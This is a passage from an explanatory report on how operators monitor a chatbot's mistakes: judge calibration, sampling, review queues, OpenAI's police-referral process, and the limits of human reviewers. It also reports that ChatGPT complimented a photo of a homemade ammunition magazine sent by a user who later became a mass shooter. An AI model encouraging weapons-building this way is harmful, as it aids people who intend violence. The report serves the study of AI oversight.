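Kim also considers reading more of the items on which the judge is less reliable. In her comparisons, this lowered the number of human reviews by at most 12.9%, when the judge's ρ² was 0.8 on one type of item and 0.1 on the other. With values of 0.6 and 0.3, the reduction was barely 2%.

Her formula for two groups assumes that human ratings vary equally in both, which isn't true when the groups are flagged and unflagged answers. Only 400 of the assumed chatbot's 88,600 unflagged answers are wrong, so reviewers would rate nearly all of them correct. Ratings of the 11,400 flagged answers vary much more, because 1,600 of those are wrong. In standard stratified sampling, the number of conversations read from each group is proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its ratings. Here that means reading about 600 flagged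 and 900 unflagged conversations, then weighting the results by each group's share of traffic.

| Method, for a margin of half a point | Human reviews | Cost including the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, no judge | 3,012 | $8,250 |
| Two stages, people read at random | 2,734 | $8,290 |
| Two stages, people read by verdict | 1,506 | $4,930 |

The operator can't know the best split in advance, but an equal split would need only about 60 more reviews. Reviewers must read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read only the most alarming ones to repair them, the weights will no longer give an unbiased estimate.

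The 900 unflagged reviews also give a rough estimate of how much the judge misses. Reviewers would expect to find about four wrong answers among them. If they happened to find two, the judge's estimated recall would be 89%, but if they found seven, it would be 70%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a program that scans records of AI tests for violations. The researchers aimed to have people grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged records from each benchmark. They struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their recall estimates remained very uncertain.

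### Correcting the judge's flag rate

Could the operator use the judge's flag rate without new human reviews every time? The raw rate of 11.4% is nearly six times the true error rate, but the operator can correct it if it knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Rearranging the formula that links the flag rate to the base rate gives

error rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

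For the assumed chatbot, this is (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2%. Epidemiologists have used the correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges.

The result depends heavily on the false positive rate. If the true rate is 11% instead of the 10% that the operator measured, the same flags imply an error rate of 0.6%. If it is 9%, they imply 3.4%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore calculate a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge:

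variance = [f(1 − f) / N + (1 − e)² × a(1 − a) / g + e² × r(1 − r) / b] / (r − a)²

Here f is the flag rate, e the error rate, a the false positive rate and r the recall. The judge rates N conversations, and people have checked its verdicts on g good answers and b bad ones. In one example, about 200 checked answers give an interval ten points wide. That may be enough to compare two mediocre models, but it is too wide to be useful for estimating an error rate of 2%.

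To estimate the error rate within a margin of half a point, the assumed operator would have to know the judge's false positive rate to within about 0.36 points. The operator would need to review more than 27,000 good answers to measure it that precisely, nine times as many as it would review to estimate the error rate directly. The correction can therefore save money only if the operator reuses the same measurement of the judge for a long time.

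It also wastes information, because the checked answers show how often the chatbot is wrong as well as how often the judge is. Shen and colleagues propose a method that uses both. It finds the chatbot error rate, judge recall and judge false positive rate that best fit all the human and judge ratings. It keeps the judge's recall and false positive rate within plausible ranges calculated from the human ratings, and these ranges narrow as people rate more answers.

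Shen and colleagues tested this on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small language model. They compared mean squared errors (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth). The basic method lowered this error by up to about 9%. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, with the largest gains when human ratings were scarce. With a 30% reduction, an operator could get the same accuracy from about 30% fewer reviews, which is useful but won't change what the operator can afford.

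The method accepts a small bias in exchange for more stable estimates. In a simplified version that fixes the judge's error rates in advance, collecting more data does not remove the bias. Errors in the assumed false positive rate matter most when failures are rare. At a base rate of 2%, a one-point error in the false positive rate distorts the estimate 49 times as much as a one-point error in recall.

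### Failures too rare for a sample

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% would take some ten million random tests. Their method for avoiding so many tests starts from the observation that failures cluster. They generated many versions of simple maths problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's mistakes occurred when the fraction was 2/7.

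To find such weak spots, their software generates a batch of questions, checks which ones the model gets wrong, and makes the names and numbers in those questions more likely to appear in the next batch. After ten rounds, it estimates the overall failure rate, using importance-sampling weights to correct for the skewed sampling. In the best case, random testing needed 156 times as many runs. Most gains were far smaller, often between twofold and tenfold, and there was almost no gain where the failures were spread out.

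In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate the rate of a rare failure by first making it more common. They compare a model's word probabilities before and after training meant to suppress a fault, such as writing insecure code, and shift them in the opposite direction until the fault appears often. From about 1,000 labelled answers, they calculate how quickly the fault becomes less frequent as the shift shrinks, and extrapolate to the unadjusted model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. The method requires word probabilities from both versions of the model, which a company that rents its chatbot generally can't get. The evidence also comes from only one small model writing short pieces of code.

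Both methods measure how often a model fails on test questions that researchers chose, not on live traffic, so an operator still needs to know how often customers ask such questions. If a model fails on one in 1,000 questions about infant doses, and 0.5% of 100,000 daily conversations contain such a question, the chatbot gives one dangerous answer about every two days.

### Finding problems nobody has named

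Strata and suspicion scores reflect the problems the operator already worries about. Suppose the chatbot gives 50 customers a day the wrong rebooking rule for one cancelled route. A random sample of 3,012 conversations would contain one or two of these errors among about 60 wrong answers, so a reviewer would be unlikely to notice a pattern.

Clustering can bring the 50 together. A program converts each conversation, or a summary of it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are close. Anthropic's Clio (2024) was an early large system of this kind. A language model summarised conversations with Claude, the software grouped similar summaries, and the model titled each group, so staff could see patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic later used Clio in its Economic Index to study what work people do with Claude.

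A cluster shows what customers talk about, but someone has to read some of its conversations to learn whether the answers are right. A sudden new cluster about one route is a good place to start. So are conversations that resemble known failures, as Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) found with 5,694 test prompts in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. When they gave one model each prompt five times, 7.50% of its answers were unsafe. When they gave it each prompt 150 times, the rate was almost the same (7.54%), but the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554. A sample can therefore give a precise error rate and still miss many of the prompts that can produce unsafe answers.

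When the prompts that had passed all five attempts were ranked by features of their wording and meaning, the top tenth contained 25% of those that failed later. Ranking them only by their similarity to known failures did almost as well, at 24%. For a second model, the top tenth contained only 19%. Similarity therefore helps find hidden failures, but most of them are outside the top tenth.

### When an old estimate no longer applies

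An error rate applies to one chatbot under one set of policies. If an airline shortens its refund deadline and the chatbot keeps quoting the old one, answers that reviewers approved before the change become wrong. The operator has to draw a new sample, and must also correct the old human ratings before using them to test a judge.

When a chatbot switches to a new model, the judge's mistakes can change along with the chatbot's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well two judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. The measure, Youden's J, is recall minus the false positive rate, so it is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. In biology, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers but 0.09 on the other's, barely better than guessing. The differences were much smaller in mathematics. When Fiedler used one model's calibration to correct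 the ratings of both, one comparison gave the wrong result, with high confidence, about which model was more accurate.

The same could happen to the assumed chatbot after an update. Suppose the new model gives wrong answers 3% of the time instead of 2%, but writes more clearly, so the judge wrongly flags only 9% of good answers instead of 10%. The flag rate falls from 11.4% to 11.1%. With the old calibration, the correction formula would estimate an error rate of 1.6%, so the operator would think the chatbot had improved even though 1,000 more customers a day were getting a wrong answer.

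Fresh human reviews would reveal the change, but not immediately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 3%, an operator needs about 3,800 random reviews of each version, which cost roughly $21,000 in total. If the operator sends part of its traffic to each version, it can collect these reviews before switching everyone to the new one.

Some changes come without notice, for instance when a provider updates a rented model. A small daily sample is the only protection against them that doesn't depend on the judge, but it detects them slowly. In 500 reviews a day, the assumed operator would normally find between 4 and 17 wrong answers. At an error rate of 3%, it would find about 15, which is within the normal range for a single day.

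## Deciding which conversations go to a person, and how soon

To help a customer who has just received a wrong answer, the operator has to act on that conversation soon enough to make a difference. A random sample does little for that customer. The assumed chatbot's automatic check flags 11,400 answers a day, 1,600 of them wrong, and the software needs a rule for what happens to each flagged answer.

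### Hold, hand over, warn or release

The software can hold a flagged answer until a reviewer approves it, or block it and pass the customer to a live agent, an employee who takes over the conversation. It can also send the answer with a warning, or send it normally and queue it for later review.

Reading all the flags at four minutes each takes 760 hours a day, which requires 127 reviewers and costs about $31,200. The table applies each choice to every flag. The calculation is based on reviewers recognising every wrong answer and a live agent needing eight minutes, because the agent has to answer the question as well as read the conversation.

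| Choice | Customer's wait | Staff cost a day | The 1,600 wrong answers | The 9,800 good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for review | At least 4 minutes | $31,200 | Never reach the customer | Arrive late |
| Hand over to an agent | Until an agent is free | $62,400 | Never reach the customer | An agent repeats the chatbot's work |
| Release with a warning | None | Almost nothing | Reach the customer with a warning | Carry a needless warning |
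| Release, review later | None | $31,200 | Reach the customer, who may get a correction in time | Arrive normally |

Holding answers requires spare reviewers. If traffic is steady day and night, 475 flags arrive every hour and keep an average of 31.7 reviewers busy. But flags don't arrive at even intervals, so a team of 32 would often fall behind. Call centres estimate the resulting wait with a formula that goes back to the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang:

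average wait = P × m / (c − a)

Here c is the number of reviewers at their desks, a is the average number who are busy, m is the minutes per review, and P is the chance that everyone is busy when a flag arrives. With 32 reviewers, a customer would wait about 11 minutes before anyone opened the conversation. With 34 the wait falls to one minute, and with 36 to about 20 seconds. The 127 reviewers come to about 42 on each of three shifts, so the operator could keep the wait to about 20 seconds if no more than six were away from their desks at once. It would need more people during the day, when most customers write.

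The customer also has to wait while the reviewer reads. Some people will leave if they have to wait four minutes in a chat where answers normally take two seconds. Holding an answer works better by email, or in an app that can notify the customer when it is ready. In a live chat, the operator should set a time limit and decide in advance what the software does when time runs out. The software can send an answer about baggage without review at that point, but it should not send one about a drug dose.

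Handing a conversation to an agent makes most sense when the customer needs something a reviewer can't give, such as an exception to a rule or a follow-up question about their circumstances. It is a poor use of the agent's time when the chatbot's answer was right, which is the case for six in seven flagged answers.

Warnings are cheap, but customers will soon ignore them if six out of seven appear on good answers. A general caution that the chatbot can make mistakes is probably the least useful kind. Even a link to the correct rule may not help, since Moffatt never opened the one he received. Quoting the relevant sentence of the policy next to the answer would have made the error much easier to notice.

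A warning can also be about what the user is doing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) describes a warning screen for users who try to generate sexual material involving children. The screen directs them to specialised support, and OpenAI suspends their accounts for 24 hours.

### How long each kind of harm can wait

How long a flagged answer can wait for review depends on how soon the user is likely to act on it. The table gives a rough guide based on judgment rather than measurement.

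| Subject of the flag | When harm can occur | What the software does | When a person looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons instructions | Once the user has the text | Withholds the answer | Later, to check for mistaken blocks and repeated attempts |
| A drug dose | Within minutes or hours | Withholds the answer and hands over | At once, and the person must be qualified |
| A user who may harm themselves or someone else | Unknown | Withholds dangerous details and shows emergency contacts | Within minutes |
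| A fare rule or refund deadline | When the customer books, or the deadline passes | Releases the answer, ideally with the rule | The same day |
| A slip in a product description | Rarely | Releases the answer | Only if it falls in the random sample |

Suppose that half of the people who receive a certain kind of wrong answer act on it within a time h, half of the rest within another h, and so on. The share whom a correction can still help after a delay of t is

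share = 0.5^(t / h)

If the half-life h is one day for fare rules and half an hour for drug doses, a review after four hours can still help 89% of the affected customers who asked about fares, but fewer than 1% of those who asked about doses. These half-lives are invented, but an operator could estimate real ones from its records, for instance by measuring how soon customers book a flight after asking about a fare.

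### When flags arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose the operator can pay for only 5,000 reviews a day, which takes 56 reviewers and costs about $13,700. The backlog then grows by 6,400 conversations a day. If reviewers read flags in the order they arrived, a flag raised t days after the queue started waits

t × (11,400 / 5,000 − 1) = 1.28 × t days

A flag raised on day 4 waits about five days. If the share of customers a correction can still help halves each day, only 3% can be helped by then. After 30 days, 192,000 conversations are unread and a new flag waits more than five weeks. The reviewers are fully occupied and find about 700 wrong answers a day, but nearly all of them too late for a correction to help.

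If reviewers read the newest flags first, they would find the same number of wrong answers, and find them while many customers could still benefit. The other 6,400 flags a day would go unread, but the operator doesn't have the staff to read them all, whatever order it used. It can delete old flags from the queue after using a random sample of them to look for faults in its documents.

If all 5,000 reviews go to flags, they cover about 700 wrong answers, at roughly $19.50 per wrong answer, compared with 100 in a random sample of the same size. The operator still needs some random reviews, but setting aside 500 of the 5,000 for them lowers the total only to about 640.

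Urgent flags need priority, and a small urgent queue needs more staff than its size suggests. If 300 flags a day are urgent and reading them takes 20 hours, one reviewer on duty at all times could in theory keep up. But by Erlang's formula, the average wait would be 20 minutes, compared with about 50 seconds with two reviewers. The two would each be busy with urgent flags less than half the time, so they could read ordinary flags in between, as long as they dropped these when an urgent one arrived.

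A better check also shortens the queue. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests and still found the same number of abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be correct. With the same improvement, the assumed chatbot's check would raise about 5,930 flags a day, and the same 5,000 reviews would reach about 1,350 wrong answers instead of 700.

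### Which flags to read first

Reviewers can do better still if the software puts the most useful reviews at the top of the queue. The obvious method is to sort by risk, the estimated chance that an answer is wrong. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes reviews on errors that nobody can easily correct. They rank answers by

review value = r × c × h / q

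where r is the risk, c the repairability, h the impact of the error and q the cost of the review. Repairability is the product of two scores between 0 and 1: whether the evidence contains the correct information, and how clearly it points to a single correction.

Two hypothetical flagged answers take equally long to review. One is 80% likely to make a rule sound broader than it is, a fairly serious mistake that is hard to correct (c = 0.09, h = 2). The other is 40% likely to give the wrong number of days for a refund, a less serious mistake that is easy to correct from the policy page (c = 1, h = 1). The review value is 0.144 for the first answer and 0.40 for the refund answer, so the reviewer should open the refund answer first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

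When reviews take different amounts of time, sorting by this ratio doesn't always produce the best set. Finding the best set is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves fitting the most valuable items into a limited space. With thousands of short reviews, the sorted set should be almost as good as the best one.

Park and colleagues use two measures of what remains after the review budget runs out:

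wrong-answer exposure ratio = unreviewed wrong answers / all wrong answers

post-repair residual exposure = 1 − (reviewed wrong answers that are repairable / all wrong answers)

The exposure ratio counts a wrong answer as dealt with once someone has reviewed it, while residual exposure also requires that the evidence allow a definite correction.

The ranking was tested on 720 answers built from public collections of financial questions and scientific claims. Half were correct and half contained a planted error. The reviewers could examine 20%, or 144 answers.

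| Order of review | Left unreviewed | Still exposed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| By risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| By review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

With 144 reviews and 360 wrong answers, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. Both rankings were almost perfect at selecting wrong answers, but sorting by risk selected about 43 repairable errors, while sorting by review value selected about 102.

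The next table shows the scores that Park and colleagues gave each kind of error and the share of each kind that the review-value ranking left unread in one run.

| Planted error | Repairability | Impact | Product | Left unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Wrong conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 63% |
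| Overstated scope | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% |

Reviewers would have seen nearly every wrong number but no overstated claims. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by their impact, the review-value ranking left a larger share unreviewed (0.668) than sorting by risk did (0.549). An operator that cares most about rare, serious mistakes might therefore prefer sorting by risk, which is also simpler.

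The result depends on scores that the researchers assumed. Raising both components of repairability by 0.2 removed the method's advantage, as it then left 88.8% of wrong answers exposed, compared with 88.1% for sorting by risk. The main test involved no human reviewers, and a rule determined whether repairs succeeded. Nobody has yet tried the method on live customer conversations. All four authors work for Tynapse, a company in Seoul.

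The assumed chatbot also has far fewer wrong answers than the test. But the operator would rank only flagged answers, 14% of which are wrong. In a version of the test where 15% of the answers were wrong, ranking by review value lowered residual exposure from 0.681 to 0.555, so it might still help the operator.

The definition of repair is a bigger problem. The test doesn't count withdrawing an answer as a repair, although a reviewer who sees that a dose looks wrong can stop the message without knowing the right dose. For a chatbot, c would be better defined as the chance that a person can still prevent the harm. That chance is high for an answer on hold and falls with every hour after release, so the same formula would move recent flags up the queue.

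### Learning when a person would do better

A high risk score doesn't mean a person would give a better answer, because some questions are hard for everyone. In learned deferral (which researchers usually call "learning to defer"), developers train a program on past cases that show how well both the model and people did, so that it can decide which cases to send to a person.

Suppose the chatbot gets 6% of questions about bereavement fares wrong and an employee gets 1% wrong. For questions about how a foreign court would interpret a contract, the error rates are 20% for the chatbot and 18% for the employee. Sending 1,000 fare questions to employees prevents 50 wrong answers, while sending 1,000 legal questions prevents 20. A rule based only on the chatbot's error rate would send the legal questions first.

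Park and colleagues mention versions of this method that limit how much work each expert receives. Without such a limit, the program could send every difficult question to the best expert.

The operator needs records of how people answered a broad range of questions, including easy ones that it would normally leave to the chatbot. These records become outdated when the chatbot, the policy or the staff change. A new operator would probably do better to start with simple rules for each topic while collecting the data for learned deferral.

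### Errors that users report

Users can also flag answers, with a button in the chat or by making a complaint. They have information that an automatic check lacks, such as what happened when they tried to follow the advice.

Suppose 5% of the assumed chatbot's customers who receive a wrong answer report it, and 0.5% of those who receive a good answer report it by mistake or because they dislike the rule. That gives 100 justified and 490 unjustified reports a day, a precision of 17%. If the reports are independent of the automatic check, the check has also flagged 80 of the 100 wrong answers reported and missed the other 20.

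An answer with both an automatic flag and a user report has a 62% chance of being wrong, much higher than with either signal alone, so it should go near the top of the queue. But treating the two signals as independent is optimistic, because both the check and the customer may miss a plausible error.

Reports often come too late to help the person who makes them, as in Moffatt's case, but they can still lead the operator to other customers who received the same answer. Reviewing all 590 reports would cost about $1,600 a day, which seems worthwhile if even a few of them lead to such customers.

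### How ChatGPT conversations reach the police

Someone who reviews answers about fares can look up the rule. When a flag concerns possible violence, the reviewer has to judge what a stranger intends to do, and no document can settle that. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how the company handles such flags:

1. Automatic systems flag a conversation or an account.
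2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context, including the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer examination.
3. Staff investigate the most serious cases and assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
4. If the conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

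OpenAI bans users for serious violations, and most cases end there, though users can appeal. In rare cases where a teenager shows signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert parents who have linked their accounts, without letting them read the conversations.

An earlier policy, which Al-Sibai quoted on the news site Futurism, allowed referrals for "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". The April version adds that a user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time. This gives reviewers more freedom to report a worrying case but less guidance about when not to.

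OpenAI can also give information to governments that ask for it, but its policy requires valid legal process or a good-faith belief that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026).

The number of messages makes all this difficult. At the earlier rough estimate of 4.4 billion messages a day, a check that wrongly flagged one message in a million would raise 4,400 false flags a day. Reading them for four minutes each would take about 49 reviewers. This calculation only illustrates how small error rates add up, because OpenAI has not published its real flag rate and it flags accounts and conversations as well as single messages.

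### The account that OpenAI closed in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had closed an account that Van Rootselaar used to discuss scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some worried employees urged OpenAI to alert the authorities, but OpenAI did not.

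OpenAI detected the messages in June 2025, and employees read them long before the shooting, so a shorter queue or more reviewers would probably have changed nothing. The disagreement was over what to do next. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays the Journal's reporting, employees saw the messages as a sign of potential real-world violence, but OpenAI's leaders decided against contacting the police. The company later said it would refer the same account today, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

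Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT after the account was closed. Mother Jones describes repeated conversations between June 2025 and February 2026 about building and using firearms, as well as discussions of explosives and fantasies about mass shootings. In one exchange, the chatbot complimented a photograph of a homemade ammunition magazine. OpenAI said it found a second account only after the police identified the shooter.

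The company also failed to detect that a user it had banned was back. The public record doesn't show whether automatic checks flagged any of the later conversations. Either the checks missed clear warning signs, or they raised flags that went unread or reached someone who took no effective action. An outsider can't tell which happened without knowing when each flag, if any, appeared and when someone opened it.

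OpenAI has admitted that its safety features are less reliable in long or repeated chats, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*. In April 2026 the company said it had improved how ChatGPT recognises warning signs that become clear only over a long conversation.

Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The reasons for not calling are in dispute. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims.

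### Why OpenAI reported so few users

OpenAI typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to the Journal's reporting, relayed by Mint. At one internal meeting, staff from several departments went through about ten cases to work out when the company should report a user. Investigators wanted far more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy, a view Altman had reportedly also expressed.

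The company also worried about reporting too many people. It said an unannounced police visit may distress a young person and their family. People may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts if they expect a police visit, and then nobody can direct them to help.

Two cases discussed at the meeting show how hard the choice can be. OpenAI reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. It did not report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. By the time of the Journal's report, employees knew of no violence by the Texas teenager. Neither that outcome nor the Tumbler Ridge shooting is enough on its own to show whether the earlier evidence justified a referral.

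A simple rule makes the disagreement clearer. Refer a user if

p × s × k > 1 − p

where p is the chance that the user will carry out an attack, s is the chance that a referral would prevent it, and k is how many times worse an attack is than a mistaken police visit. Suppose s is 50%. If k is 100, OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 1 in 50 chance of attacking. If k is 1,000, the cut-off is about 1 in 500. Two careful people can therefore read the same conversation, agree on the risk and still disagree about calling the police.

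At either cut-off, most of the borderline users OpenAI referred would never have attacked anyone. Reviewers also can't apply a low cut-off precisely, because no one can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 50 from a risk of 1 in 500 by reading a chat. The best a company can do is probably to write down its criteria, apply them consistently and compare its past decisions with what happened afterwards.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

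OpenAI now reports far more people to law enforcement. In a post on 30 October 2026, it said it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter, as Constantin reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The earlier rate of 15 to 30 a year works out to about four to eight a quarter, so the number has risen roughly 27- to 53-fold. Growth in users explains little of this, since ChatGPT's weekly users less than doubled between July 2025 and September 2026. But the older figure comes from people familiar with the matter and the newer one from the company, and the two may not cover the same things.

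The increase could reflect a lower threshold for referral, better detection or both, but it doesn't show how many referrals were justified. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not break the total down by country or type of threat, or disclose how many cases led to arrests or charges.

OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son.

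His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the police had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to use. A question can look different depending on whether the user raised the subject or was responding to the chatbot. Sending both sides of the conversation would disclose more private information but give the police a fairer basis for deciding what to do.

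Some of OpenAI's new measures take effect before anyone considers calling the police. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. An unjustified interruption does much less damage than an unjustified police visit, so OpenAI can interrupt a conversation on weaker evidence. It can also do this without waiting for a reviewer. But as Van Rootselaar's second account showed, restricting an account doesn't necessarily stop its user.

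OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to including the number of referrals by country, of banned accounts or of automatically ended chats. To tell whether problems lie in detecting conversations, reviewing them promptly or deciding what to do about them, outsiders would also need to know how long flags waited for a reviewer and how often staff recommended a referral that the company declined to make.

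## How reliably human reviewers catch wrong answers

The staffing and queue calculations for the assumed chatbot are based on reviewers recognising every wrong answer they open. Suppose instead that they recognise 70%. Of the 2,000 wrong answers a day, the automatic check with 80% recall flags 1,600. Reviewers who read every flagged answer before release stop 1,120 of these and approve the other 480. The check misses another 400, so 880 wrong answers a day reach users.

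share stopped = recall of the check × recall of the reviewers = 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

Even if the check caught every wrong answer, these reviewers would still let 600 through. The 70% figure may also be too high, because doctors did much worse in a test that closely resembles this kind of review.

### Doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes how, in 2025, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary-care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for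 a stomach bug.

Twenty doctors reviewed AI-written drafts that contained four errors. At least 13 of them missed any given error, so their overall recall was at most 35% (28 of 80 chances). Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited, and others edited the text but left the error in. Only one doctor caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

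This was a small simulation, and doctors may take more care with their own patients. But 22% of the drafts contained errors, an unusually high share that should have made errors easier to catch than in ordinary work. With a recall of 35%, the assumed chatbot's reviewers would stop 560 wrong answers a day, and 1,440 would reach users.

### Attention and rare errors

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Later researchers found similar declines in many monitoring tasks.

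Mackworth's signals disappeared immediately, while a chatbot's answer stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and radiology, where radiologists can look at an image for as long as they like. His result is therefore a reason to worry about long shifts, but operators can't use it to estimate how quickly reviewers of text get worse.

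The rarity of errors is probably a bigger problem. In an artificial baggage-screening task run by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible to it too.

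People may miss rare targets out of habit, because those who nearly always answer "nothing here" start to give that answer too quickly. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most of these misses to drifting attention, based on a study in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

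These experiments used images, so the percentages may not carry over to text. If the effect does carry over, the share of errors that the assumed operator's reviewers catch would depend on which conversations they read. In a random sample, 2% of the answers are wrong, compared with 14% of flagged answers, or 62% if the check has a false positive rate of 1%. A check with fewer false alarms would then help reviewers catch more of the errors in their queue.

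Missed errors also distort the measured error rate. If the true rate is 2% and reviewers catch 70% of wrong answers without rejecting any good ones, a random sample will show an error rate of 1.4%. If they also reject 1% of good answers by mistake, it will show about 2.4%. When 300 reviews find no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3 / (0.7 × 300), or about 1.4%, compared with 1% if reviewers caught every error.

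The distortion can also change over time. Suppose a better model halves the true error rate from 2% to 1%, and reviewers' recall drops from 70% to 60% because errors have become rarer. The measured rate would fall from 1.4% to 0.6%, so the improvement would look like 57% instead of 50%.

### Accepting the machine's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

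| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. The researchers made up the suggestions, and 30% of the later ones were false, so the figures don't predict error rates with a real product.

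The bias is hard to remove because good suggestions help people. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made them about ten times as likely to make an accurate decision. Incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some evidence on the other side. Researchers tried to tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and could do little better than guess. This suggests that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it doesn't show how many of its errors they would have noticed.

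*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables in company reports. Participants who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to reject it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect.

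A similar incentive could easily arise in customer service. In the earlier cost example, a reviewer who rejects an answer spends ten minutes writing to the customer and fixing the document, while approving the answer takes one click. An operator can remove this incentive by letting reviewers reject an answer with one click and giving the correction to someone else.

### Invented citations and missing facts

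Lawyers have strong reasons to check AI-written text, since they sign it and courts can punish them for mistakes. Yet Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number rises each year. Naito mentions a case in which neither the lawyer nor the trial court noticed that precedents cited in a filing did not exist. The court relied on them in an order, which an appeal court later vacated. Reviewers at leading scientific conferences have also missed fabricated references in papers.

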